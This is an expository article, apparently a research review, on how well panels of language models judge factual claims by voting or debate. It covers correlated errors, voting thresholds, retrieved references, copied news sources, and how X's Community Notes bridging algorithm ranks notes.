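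Letting models reason before they vote might also reduce shared errors, but the evidence conflicts. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Li and Hai found that reasoning reduced latent correlation among eleven open-weight models. On false claims in the fact-verification task, it fell by about 0.19 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.40). For eight leading commercial models, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether reasoning raised or lowered the correlation. Those models were already highly correlated, at 0.78 on wrong answers in the misconceptions task, which fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found in older models.

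Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models both a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The rate of false consensus is at least the fraction of statement pairs for which this happens. It can be much higher, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

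### How many approvals to require

Measured correlations can also help choose a voting threshold. Li and Hai define the loss of a committee as the share of good items it rejects plus *κ* times the share of bad items it accepts. *κ* combines how common bad items are with how much more harmful it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. If *κ* is 4, for example, a committee that rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones has a loss of 0.10 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.50, or 50 on Li and Hai's scale.

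They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, used these to choose how many approvals each committee should require, and measured the loss on the other half. Averaged over values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4, the results were:

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

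More than four fifths of the improvement came from choosing a threshold to suit the losses from different errors, which requires only each model's error rates. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by another 1.73 units (confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). It changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but most of those changes must have had little effect. A platform that has labelled claims but no reliable estimate of correlation can therefore get most of the improvement. Committees of repeated samples from one model gained only 2% from the whole procedure, because their votes were almost always unanimous.

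Requiring more approvals is not always safer. Li and Hai show that if models are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight of nine. In a fact-checking panel, this could happen if true claims usually drew at least one objection while a few very convincing falsehoods were approved by every model. This possibility is theoretical and depends on how much the correlations differ, but Li and Hai found some pairs of models with higher correlations on bad items, especially in the fact-verification and misconceptions tasks.

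### Where panels help

The best-known argument for panels of language models is *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, who used a panel of three models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, to grade the output of other models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, cite it as showing that a small, diverse panel can outperform a single large judge. Kohli says it compared the panel with the average individual judge. Neither description compares the panel with its own best member, so the result as they describe it is compatible with Kohli's. It is also useful because a user may prefer a few cheap models to one expensive model. But the models are now several generations old, and the result does not show that a panel of today's models would beat a leading one.

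When recent votes among language models do beat the best single model, the margin tends to be very small. Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models decide whether answers to exam-style questions were correct, given a reference solution. The best jury of three was right on 89.61% of 64,824 judgments, and the best single model on 89.55%. The difference of 0.06 percentage points is half the standard error, and the jury was the best of ten they tried. Kohli's gain of 0.2 points on MNLI is no more convincing.

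Fortuna and Bertalanič report a clearer gain, but it came from averaging instead of voting. Their models estimated quantities for which an answer within a factor of ten is useful. Averaging the estimates of five models from different families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, gave better results than any of the five alone. On questions with discrete answers, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest. Errors can cancel in an average when one model guesses too high and another too low, while a vote can only choose among the answers given. Averaging many estimates from a single model helped much less, because all of that model's samples shared about 87% of the squared error.

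Larger panels can also do better than smaller ones even when their models' errors are correlated. When Li and Hai increased random committees from three models to 25, the loss on fact verification fell from 0.245 to 0.194. The loss also fell on code review and the misconceptions task, but rose slightly on mathematics, from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing on mathematics, and adding such voters is not expected to help.

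*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* combined the answers of fifteen models by vote. The vote scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average model (74.6%) but below each of the four strongest, the best of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Unequal ability must also have contributed, because the two weakest models were right on fewer than 60% of the questions and their votes counted as much as those of the strongest.

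At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the 305 questions. Each question had four options, so fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore no evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers but that voting fails to recover them, or that a better way of combining the votes could have matched Gemini, let alone approached a perfect score.

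## Tests of language-model panels on fact-checking

Kohli found that nine models were worth about two independent votes when comparing sentences and grading chatbot answers. Several studies from 2026 tested panels on factual claims instead. Their results depend heavily on what the models are given to read before voting.

### False consensus on altered facts

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) built a panel of three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B). They took 300 true claims from FEVER and 300 altered ones in which a number was wrong, then made a second set of the same size in which a name was wrong. The models saw only the claim and answered true or false from memory. All three accepted, for instance, that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013, two days after the real date. They also accepted that the charity MusiCares had named Elton John its person of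 the year in 2013, when it had named Bruce Springsteen.

| Result on altered claims | Wrong numbers | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| Accepted by all three models | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Actual rate divided by expected rate | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| The same ratio on claims that GPT-4o recognised as false | 3.1 | 18.1 |

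The last row leaves out claims that may be hard for any model. If such claims had caused the false consensus, the ratio should have fallen towards 1, but it rose. Some of the remaining claims could still be easy for GPT-4o and hard for all three small models.

False consensus was far rarer for wrong names than for wrong numbers, even though its ratio to the rate predicted by independence was higher for names (18 versus 3). The ratio for names is large because the predicted rate is so small. The small models each missed only about 13% of wrong names, so if their errors were independent, all three would miss the same one about 0.2% of the time (0.13³). A platform that relies on the panel has more reason to worry about the 19% of wrong numbers that every model missed.

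Requiring all three models to agree did not make accepted claims with numbers more likely to be true. On claims held out for testing, half of them true, a majority of the models accepted 58.1% of the true claims and 42.7% of the altered ones. The models unanimously accepted 27.3% of the true claims and 20.1% of the altered ones. Under either rule, 58% of the accepted claims were true. For claims with names, requiring unanimity raised that figure from 84% to 92%.

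### Why checking only the disputed claims is not enough

Looking up evidence costs more than asking a few small models for a verdict. An obvious economy is to accept whatever the panel agrees on and look up only the claims that divide it. Zhou and Lin compared this with other policies, using references they knew to be correct:

| Policy | Wrong numbers accepted | True claims accepted (number set) | Wrong names accepted | True claims accepted (name set) |
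|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| References for disputed claims | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| References for claims the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| References for all claims | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Looking up only the disputed claims corrected every split vote. But this policy still accepted 20.1% of wrong numbers, exactly the share that all three models had accepted without references. Because the models agreed on those claims, the policy never looked them up, so better references would not lower the figure. Looking up every claim that the majority accepts catches these errors, with 50% to 62% fewer model calls than looking up everything, but it cannot correct the majority's rejections of true claims.

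Unanimous answers to medical questions can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight answers to a question agreed for 55% to 59% of the questions on three benchmarks, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. When the models answered again after being shown retrieved counter-evidence, the majority abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning of a possible error, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

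Zhou and Lin suggest testing a panel on labelled claims before trusting its agreement. If its error correlation and rate of false consensus are too high, the system looks up every claim that the majority accepts. Otherwise it accepts the majority's verdict. The panel passed the test on self-contradictory claims, of which the majority accepted only 1.3%. When the false claims contained altered numbers instead, the same panel accepted 43% of them. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a panel can detect kinds of falsehood that were missing from the labelled claims.

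### Trusted and retrieved references

When given trusted references, the panel never unanimously accepted an altered FEVER claim. This test was easy because the models only had to compare each claim with a reference sentence that differed in one detail.

SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is harder because its false claims are not edited versions of the reference. Without references, all three models accepted the same 10 of 190 claims that published research contradicts. With the full abstract of the relevant article, there were no false claims that all three accepted, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The models' individual rates of accepting false claims fell from 10–43% to 2–6%, and their error correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.11. References removed the false consensus mainly by making each model more accurate.

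Larger models did not make up for the lack of references. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B accepted more of the true SciFact claims than the small panel (73% against 59%). But all three models accepted 21 of the 190 false claims, compared with 10 for the small models, although the size of the gap is uncertain with so few cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that leading models make the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even when the models come from different companies.

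A working system has to find its own references. Zhou and Lin tried a simple keyword search over sentences from the abstracts. For false claims, it found relevant evidence only 30% of the time with one sentence and 44% with three.

| Reference used for claims the majority accepts | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 59.5% |
| Trusted full abstract | 1.6% | 50.5% |
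| One retrieved sentence | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Three retrieved sentences | 2.1% | 32.6% |

When retrieval was poor, the panel accepted hardly any more false claims than it did with trusted abstracts, but only about half as many true ones. The models had to label each claim as fully consistent with the reference or not, so an irrelevant sentence probably led them to answer no whether or not the claim was true.

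Poor evidence can also lead a model to give a verdict when it should answer "not enough information". In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave one model 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", together with passages from an automatic search. When the search covered only about 50 annotated passages, the model was right on 49 of these claims. When it covered all of Wikipedia, the model was right on 14, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The larger collection contained passages on the subject of each claim, and the model wrongly treated them as enough to decide it.

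### More readings, a larger model or more roles

Pavlíček and colleagues gave every procedure the same passages for each of their 300 AVeriTeC claims, to separate reading from searching. The vote of five readings corrected 17 of the single reading's errors but got 7 of its correct verdicts wrong, a net gain of 3.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7). The researchers also tested three larger models and a procedure called the Tribunal, which divides the work among several roles.

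| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Verdicts other than "not enough information" | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, one reading | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Tribunal, six versions | 153–164 | 149–168 | 77–81% |

In the Tribunal, two roles independently propose quotations that support or refute the claim, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the passages. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to prove. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor reads it the same way as the role that proposed it. It derives the verdict from the accepted quotations, and if there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

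The Tribunal's total was low because it abstained on almost half of the claims. It did better as a second opinion that replaced the single reading only if the Tribunal reached a verdict. With the 9B model in every role, this combination was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote of five, and used slightly more computation. Unlike a vote, it also produces a list of quotations that a person can inspect, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

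Two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor gave the same result on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models had proposed the quotations. Versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. The auditor therefore largely determined the result, and the Tribunal behaved much like one additional reader rather than several independent ones.

Roles filled by the same model can fail together, as they did in one case from a separate test. The researchers removed the relevant passages and left only those written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one leftover passage mentioned React 365, an unrelated prank website. Both proposing roles quoted this passage as a refutation. The auditor, the same 9B model, agreed, and the Tribunal labelled the claim refuted. With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal abstained.

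### Abstention as a shared error

The 27B model did worse than the 9B model mainly because it answered "not enough information" too often. It gave this verdict for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model, but it was the reference verdict for only 45.

One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the reference verdict. The 27B model and Gemma answered "not enough information" because nothing in the passage linked the names to the event. Their reading was more literal, and the prompt required evidence for the whole claim.

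Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning for every model. A different prompt might have closed the gap. The result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will judge better, but it does not show that larger models are generally worse at fact-checking.

The 27B Qwen model's errors were more like Gemma's than like those of the smaller Qwen model, even though Qwen and Gemma come from different developers. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the similarity was 0.78 between the 27B Qwen model and Gemma, and 0.52 between the two Qwen models. Because the 27B Qwen model and Gemma were almost equally accurate, 0.78 is close to their error correlation, and their two votes are equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes.

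Adding both of these models to the 9B model would have made a panel less accurate than the 9B model alone. The two larger models were wrong on the same 124 claims. A majority vote of the three can be right only when at least one of those two is right, so the panel could have been right on at most 176 claims, ten fewer than the 9B model.

Abstention makes errors coincide because models that wrongly abstain always give the same answer, while models that wrongly choose among "supported", "refuted" and "conflicting evidence" may pick different ones. This helps to explain why the two larger models gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those 124 claims.

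The other reason is that each model seems to apply about the same standard of proof to every claim. Suppose we could score the completeness of the evidence from 0 to 100, and the annotators reached a verdict whenever it was above 50. A model that required 80 would wrongly abstain on all claims between 50 and 80. Another that required 75 would make nearly all the same errors, even if the two had nothing else in common. A model that required 55 would make few of them. The relevant difference between models would then be how much evidence they require, which can't be inferred from who developed them.

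Pavlíček and colleagues found the same clustering in a larger comparison, in which ten models from eight families read identical passages. The reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted" for 215 claims, and individual models ended with "not enough information" on 17 to 82 of them. If the models had abstained independently at these rates, about 16 claims would have had no abstentions and fewer than one would have had seven or more.

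| Models that abstained, of ten | Claims expected if independent | Actual claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16 | 76 |
| Seven or more | fewer than 1 | 26 |

A majority vote of the ten models would have returned "not enough information" on all 26. Some of those abstentions may have been justified; the researchers did not check whether these passages contained enough evidence. The software around the models also caused 85 of the 476 abstentions by replacing any verdict that failed certain consistency rules with "not enough information".

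In another part of the study, the researchers traced the evidence and found 33 claims on which the system abstained even though one model had received everything the annotators considered necessary. The model itself had abstained on 15 of these, and the consistency rules had overturned a verdict on the other 18. In several of its own abstentions, the model did not draw an inference that the annotators had accepted. For example, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the model did not take this as proof that the film is not horror. When the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, the model sometimes responded that the passages did not discuss the event itself.

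How a system counts abstentions can change the result. If seven models abstain and three answer "refuted", counting abstentions as votes gives "not enough information", while leaving them out gives "refuted". Leaving them out recovers some correct verdicts, but it also forces a decision when the evidence is inadequate. Shared abstention is easier to manage than models wrongly agreeing that a false claim is true, because the system can pass the claims it left undecided to a person.

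### Copies counted as confirmations

A panel that reads many articles may still be relying on one source, because news outlets often reprint each other. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This is probably an underestimate, since many originals and reprints were outside the sample. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 27 were false matches, caused mostly by standard text such as login notices. Most of the genuine copies were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

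To test how models treat such copies, the researchers wrote claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
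| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated the copies as confirmations, and the note had little effect on them. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's could not have been large because it already accepted a single report as true. All four models are much weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

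The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at almost the same rates, which is understandable because the reports were their only evidence. But they mistakenly treated three copies of one report like three separately researched reports.

A divided panel can become unanimous when its models all read the same copies of a report. With one report, the four models can have unanimously accepted at most 5 of the 80 false claims, since Llama accepted no more than that. With three copies, the models individually accepted 57, 72, 80 and 61, so all four must have accepted at least 30 of the same claims, even if their rejections overlapped as little as possible. The panel would have become much more certain, although the extra copies added no new information.

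Telling a model about the copying does not reliably correct for it. When given a note about the copying, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims and none of the true ones. It had accepted 64% of the false claims from one unlabelled report, so it treated the note as a reason to distrust the three reports rather than count them as one.

A more dependable approach is to group the copies automatically and show the model only one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream in which each false claim came from one original report and ten copies. The models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true ones.

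The simulated improvement was limited because the software missed 8% of copies. If it misses each copy independently, it misses at least one of ten 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the model then receives what look like two separate sources.

The improvement was larger when the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran the software on those. In that test, a copy too different from the original to match it could still match another copy.

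| Model and reports shown | Copied false claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 57% | 51% |
| phi4, one report per group | 9% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 56% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2, one report per group | 7% | 24% |

These results somewhat overstate performance, because the same software had found the groups of copied articles. A fairer test used articles that a language model had reworded and that the software had not selected. With an added check for shared names and figures, phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 67% to 14%. Llama's acceptance of true claims fell more than phi4's, probably because repetition had made it more likely to accept those as well.

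Linking copied articles cannot make sources independent when they depend on each other in ways the text doesn't show. The check for shared names and figures recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from the same source as an earlier report, since journalists usually add details. It also barely helped when outlets coordinated on a false claim without copying each other, with phi4 accepting 62% of the false claims before the filtering and 61% after it.

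In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) use two models from different developers to check each statement in a summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. They report that this makes the summaries more accurate. But these sources may not be independent, since a Wikipedia entry and a web page can both rest on the same newspaper story.

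### What debate adds to voting

Models can discuss a claim before voting on it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Each model answers independently, then reads all the answers and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decides the answer. Debate helps only if this final vote is more accurate than a vote on the initial answers.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li prove that, in a simplified model of debate, discussion does not make the participants more accurate on average. Suppose that each of five models gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and that each then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the share of its peers who were right. That share is 0.6 on average, so the expected new probability is

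$$(1-w)\times 0.6 + w\times 0.6 = 0.6$$

A particular debate may go well or badly, but the expected value stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a *martingale*. Voting still helps, since a majority of five independent answers would be right 68% of the time, but discussion can reduce this gain by making errors coincide.

The proof assumes that models respond only to how many peers chose each answer. If models could recognise the better argument, this assumption would fail and debate might raise accuracy. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this well enough.

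The earlier experiments that Pavlíček and colleagues review had mostly discouraging results. In one, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In another, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting with the same amount of computation, but the difference was within the margin of error. These experiments mostly used general questions.

Two systems apply debate to fact-checking. In DebateCV, two models argue about AVeriTeC claims before a third, the moderator. Without special training, the moderator tended to choose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive, so debate did not remove the tendency to abstain. PROClaim, a courtroom-style system, used three judges from different model families. The judges disagreed on about half of the claims and made complementary errors. This result is more encouraging for mixed panels than the similarity of 0.78 between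 Qwen and Gemma, but it comes from small samples.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with voting when some participants had read something false. Three copies of one model answered questions about common sense, morality and facts. None were instructed to deceive, but zero to three of them received a misleading passage with the question. Each debate had a matching vote, in which the same number of copies had read the passage and none saw the others' answers. The task was not fact-checking, but a fact-checking panel faces a similar problem when some of its members' searches return a false article.

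Debate and voting were about equally accurate when none of the three copies of a model was given a misleading passage. When one copy was given the passage, debate was never significantly better, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The other two copies outnumbered the misinformed one in a vote, but in a debate it could change their answers. When two or three copies were given the passage, debate was often better than voting, by up to 24 points, although one of the three models benefited much less consistently.

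The misinformed copy had more influence because it disagreed more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. When another copy disagreed with it, that copy was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. Speaking order also mattered. Other copies adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Neither procedure makes up for a false passage that every copy has read. Three copies that had all read such a passage were 16 to 45 percentage points less accurate after debating than a single copy that had read nothing. Becker and colleagues used passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary false articles would probably do less harm.

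When all three copies of the model had read the false passage and then voted at the end of the debate, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding another model to list unsupported statements before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the copies' answers were already settled.

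## Observation of a deployed system: Community Notes

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the items and the voters. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers choose which posts to correct, write the corrections, called notes, and rate each other's notes. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. This system, Community Notes, began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. X has shown the selected notes directly under posts since November 2022. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programmes, and Meta built its rating system on X's published algorithm.

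### What contributors write and rate

A note is a short text that adds context to a post, usually with a link to a source. According to the explanatory essay *Community Notes by X*, a person needs an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and no violations of X's rules to become a contributor. Contributors can only rate notes at first and earn the right to write them later. They rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 or 0.

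Contributors therefore vote on whether a note is helpful, not on whether the post is false. An accurate note can be unhelpful, for instance if it corrects an obvious joke, and raters may find a wrong note helpful if it is well written and cites a source. A high score is evidence that a note is true only to the extent that raters notice and reward accuracy.

X's guide states that the programme "doesn't work by majority rules". American contributors tend to approve of notes that correct the other side's posts and reject notes that correct their own side's. Under a simple majority, whichever side had more active raters would decide which notes appeared. Researchers who recruit a crowd can invite equal numbers from each party, but X's raters are volunteers, and the algorithm uses only their ratings.

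### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from partisanship

The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean.
- $i_u$, the rater term, is high for people who approve of most notes.
- $i_n$, the note term, is the note's general helpfulness, and it determines whether X displays the note.
- $f_u f_n$ is the rater's factor times the note's factor. It raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

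The algorithm fits all these values together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. Its input doesn't include the raters' politics, but if one group regularly likes the notes that another dislikes, the predictions improve when the two groups have factors of opposite sign.

In this example, six people rate three notes. The overall mean is 0.5 and all the rater terms are zero. Four raters have a factor of −1 and two have a factor of +1.

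| Note | Ratings from the four | Ratings from the two | Average rating | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one side | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Moderately liked by both | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Loved by both | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With these factors, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall mean. For the first note, this is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.5 = 0. Four of the six raters called the first note helpful, so its average rating is higher than the second note's, but its note term is lower.

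The example leaves out a penalty on large values, which would change these note terms by less than 0.02. As Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the penalty is five times heavier on the note and rater terms than on the factors. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to viewpoint when it can.

This preference matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose only the four raters with a factor of −1 see a new note, and all of them call it helpful. Their ratings would look the same whether the note was good or merely suited their side. Because of the penalty, the algorithm attributes most of their approval to viewpoint and gives the note a term of only 0.08. If a hundred more raters with the same factor also called the note helpful, its term would still be 0.08.

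X shows a note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful", according to its help page. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core model requires a note term of at least 0.40. Only the third note in the table would qualify. Notes with a term below −0.05 receive the status "not helpful", and the rest stay undecided. The full system has further checks. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, describes one that blocks notes whose early support comes mostly from one side.

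### Errors that bridging corrects and errors that it misses

*Bridging* means ranking notes by the approval of people who usually disagree. In the earlier model of a two-party crowd, political balance cancels the partisan error *d* but not the shared error *s*. Bridging can remove *d* even when one side casts most of the ratings, as in the table.

Bridging does not remove *s* either. If a note repeats a health myth that people on both sides believe, both sides will rate it helpful, and the algorithm will score the note highly because of their shared mistake.

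Bridging can also miss a division of opinion that the model does not represent, because each rater has a single factor and the algorithm can only arrange people along one line. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined what that line represents in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025). They ran the core model on X's public data up to March 2025, which contained 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from 1.2 million people. For 13 countries, they also estimated the political positions of the accounts whose posts had been annotated, based on the members of parliament those accounts followed.

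In the United States, the line closely matched the left-right divide. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors of one sign, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors of the opposite sign. Across the 13 countries, an account's position on the main national political divide predicted the factor sign of notes on its posts with an average AUC of 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

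The algorithm therefore seems to find the largest political divide in each country, but a country can have more than one divide. Suppose the line runs from left to right, and a note wrongly dismisses a health agency's figures. People who distrust official institutions like the note, people who trust them dislike it, and each group has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters. The note's supporters are spread evenly along the line, so the algorithm cannot attribute their approval to a shared viewpoint. On this note it does little more than average the ratings, so the larger group's view prevails.

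Giving each rater several factors might help, but Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, expect little benefit. In the US Congress, a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes. A typical rater has also rated fewer than 1% of notes, so extra factors might mostly fit noise. The argument from Congress applies less well to countries whose politics has two major divides.

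### Most notes never appear

Of the notes that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.0% reached the display threshold, 2.8% received the status "not helpful" and 85.2% remained undecided. In the United States, the share displayed depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject of the note | Share displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| The war between Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% |
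| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| The Israeli-Palestinian conflict | 5.5% |

Notes on divisive subjects may also be worse on average, so these rates alone do not show how many good notes the system holds back. But a true note that one side rejects for partisan reasons will fail just as a false one would. In the published version of their study, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore present the low rates as a consequence of the design, and one that matters most during elections.

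Other notes stay undecided because too few people rate them. ISD, a non-profit that studies online disinformation, reports in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) that X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but that the number active each month had stayed roughly flat for two years.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Between January and March 2025, the median displayed note reached the threshold 4 hours and 47 minutes after its author submitted it, and 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by about half if they appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if they appeared after about 48 hours. More than half of the displayed notes took longer than 12 hours to appear.

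### How accurate are the displayed notes?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier studies in which displayed notes largely agreed with professional fact-checkers, and notes about COVID-19 vaccines cited credible sources. The notes are not entirely independent of the fact-checkers, because some contributors take their information from them. In the United States, 21% of notes that cited a professional fact-check reached the threshold, compared with 15% of all notes. However, only 3.5% of notes worldwide cited one, so copying from fact-checkers probably explains little of the agreement.

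These studies are evidence about the system's precision, not about how many misleading posts it misses. Even when at least five users had requested a note on a post, X displayed one only 17.1% of the time. Some of those posts may have been accurate, so 17.1% is not a true-positive rate, but it suggests that coverage is a much bigger weakness than precision. We also cannot assume that the good record of displayed notes holds for notes on divisive subjects, since few of those pass the threshold.

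### How ratings change after display

X keeps collecting ratings on a note after displaying it and removes the note if its score falls too far. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%) and later removed 30.2% of those. Notes about health and politics were more likely to be removed, and notes about science and the economy were less likely.

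The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after a note first appeared. They divided raters into those who had usually agreed with the note's writer, those who had usually disagreed, and everyone else. The table shows the change in helpful minus unhelpful ratings, per note and 15-minute interval.

| Raters | Share of ratings | Notes that stayed up | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
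| Usually agreed with the writer | 26.5% | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Everyone else | 65.6% | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Usually disagreed with the writer | 7.9% | −0.011 | −0.083 |

A simple count of ratings would have favoured the notes that disappeared. Displaying these notes raised their balance of helpful over unhelpful ratings by 0.50 per interval, compared with 0.15 for the notes that stayed up. Part of the difference arose because the notes that disappeared attracted many more new ratings. But the extra approval came from the writer's usual allies and the general group, while the writer's usual opponents became more negative. Under bridging, a small number of opponents can outweigh a larger number of supporters.

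Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised rating rather than poor quality. They found that the writers' usual opponents became more negative even about notes that cited high-quality sources, and that the scores of the disappeared notes rose the most when the algorithm was rerun without these opponents' ratings. The second result is weaker evidence, because removing the harshest critics was likely to raise the scores whether or not their criticism was fair. Some notes would also disappear without any polarisation, because a note may pass the threshold when its first raters happen to like it, then fall back as more people rate it.

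*Gaming Consensus* reports that coordinated raters can imitate a consensus and that X has deployed mitigations.

### Whose ratings should count more?

According to X's guide, the system already gives more weight to contributors who are good at recognising notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful. When it assesses a contributor's rating record, it normally counts only ratings made before the note received a status, so nobody can improve their record by copying a published result.

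Contributors can still try to guess a note's eventual status. In September 2022, X introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches that status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this encourages people to rate as they expect others to, which would make their agreement less informative.

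Several findings fit this explanation. Among 1,202 contributors who were active before and after the change, the correlation between a rating and the rater's alignment with the note fell from 0.79 to 0.53. For contributors on the smaller political side, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors.

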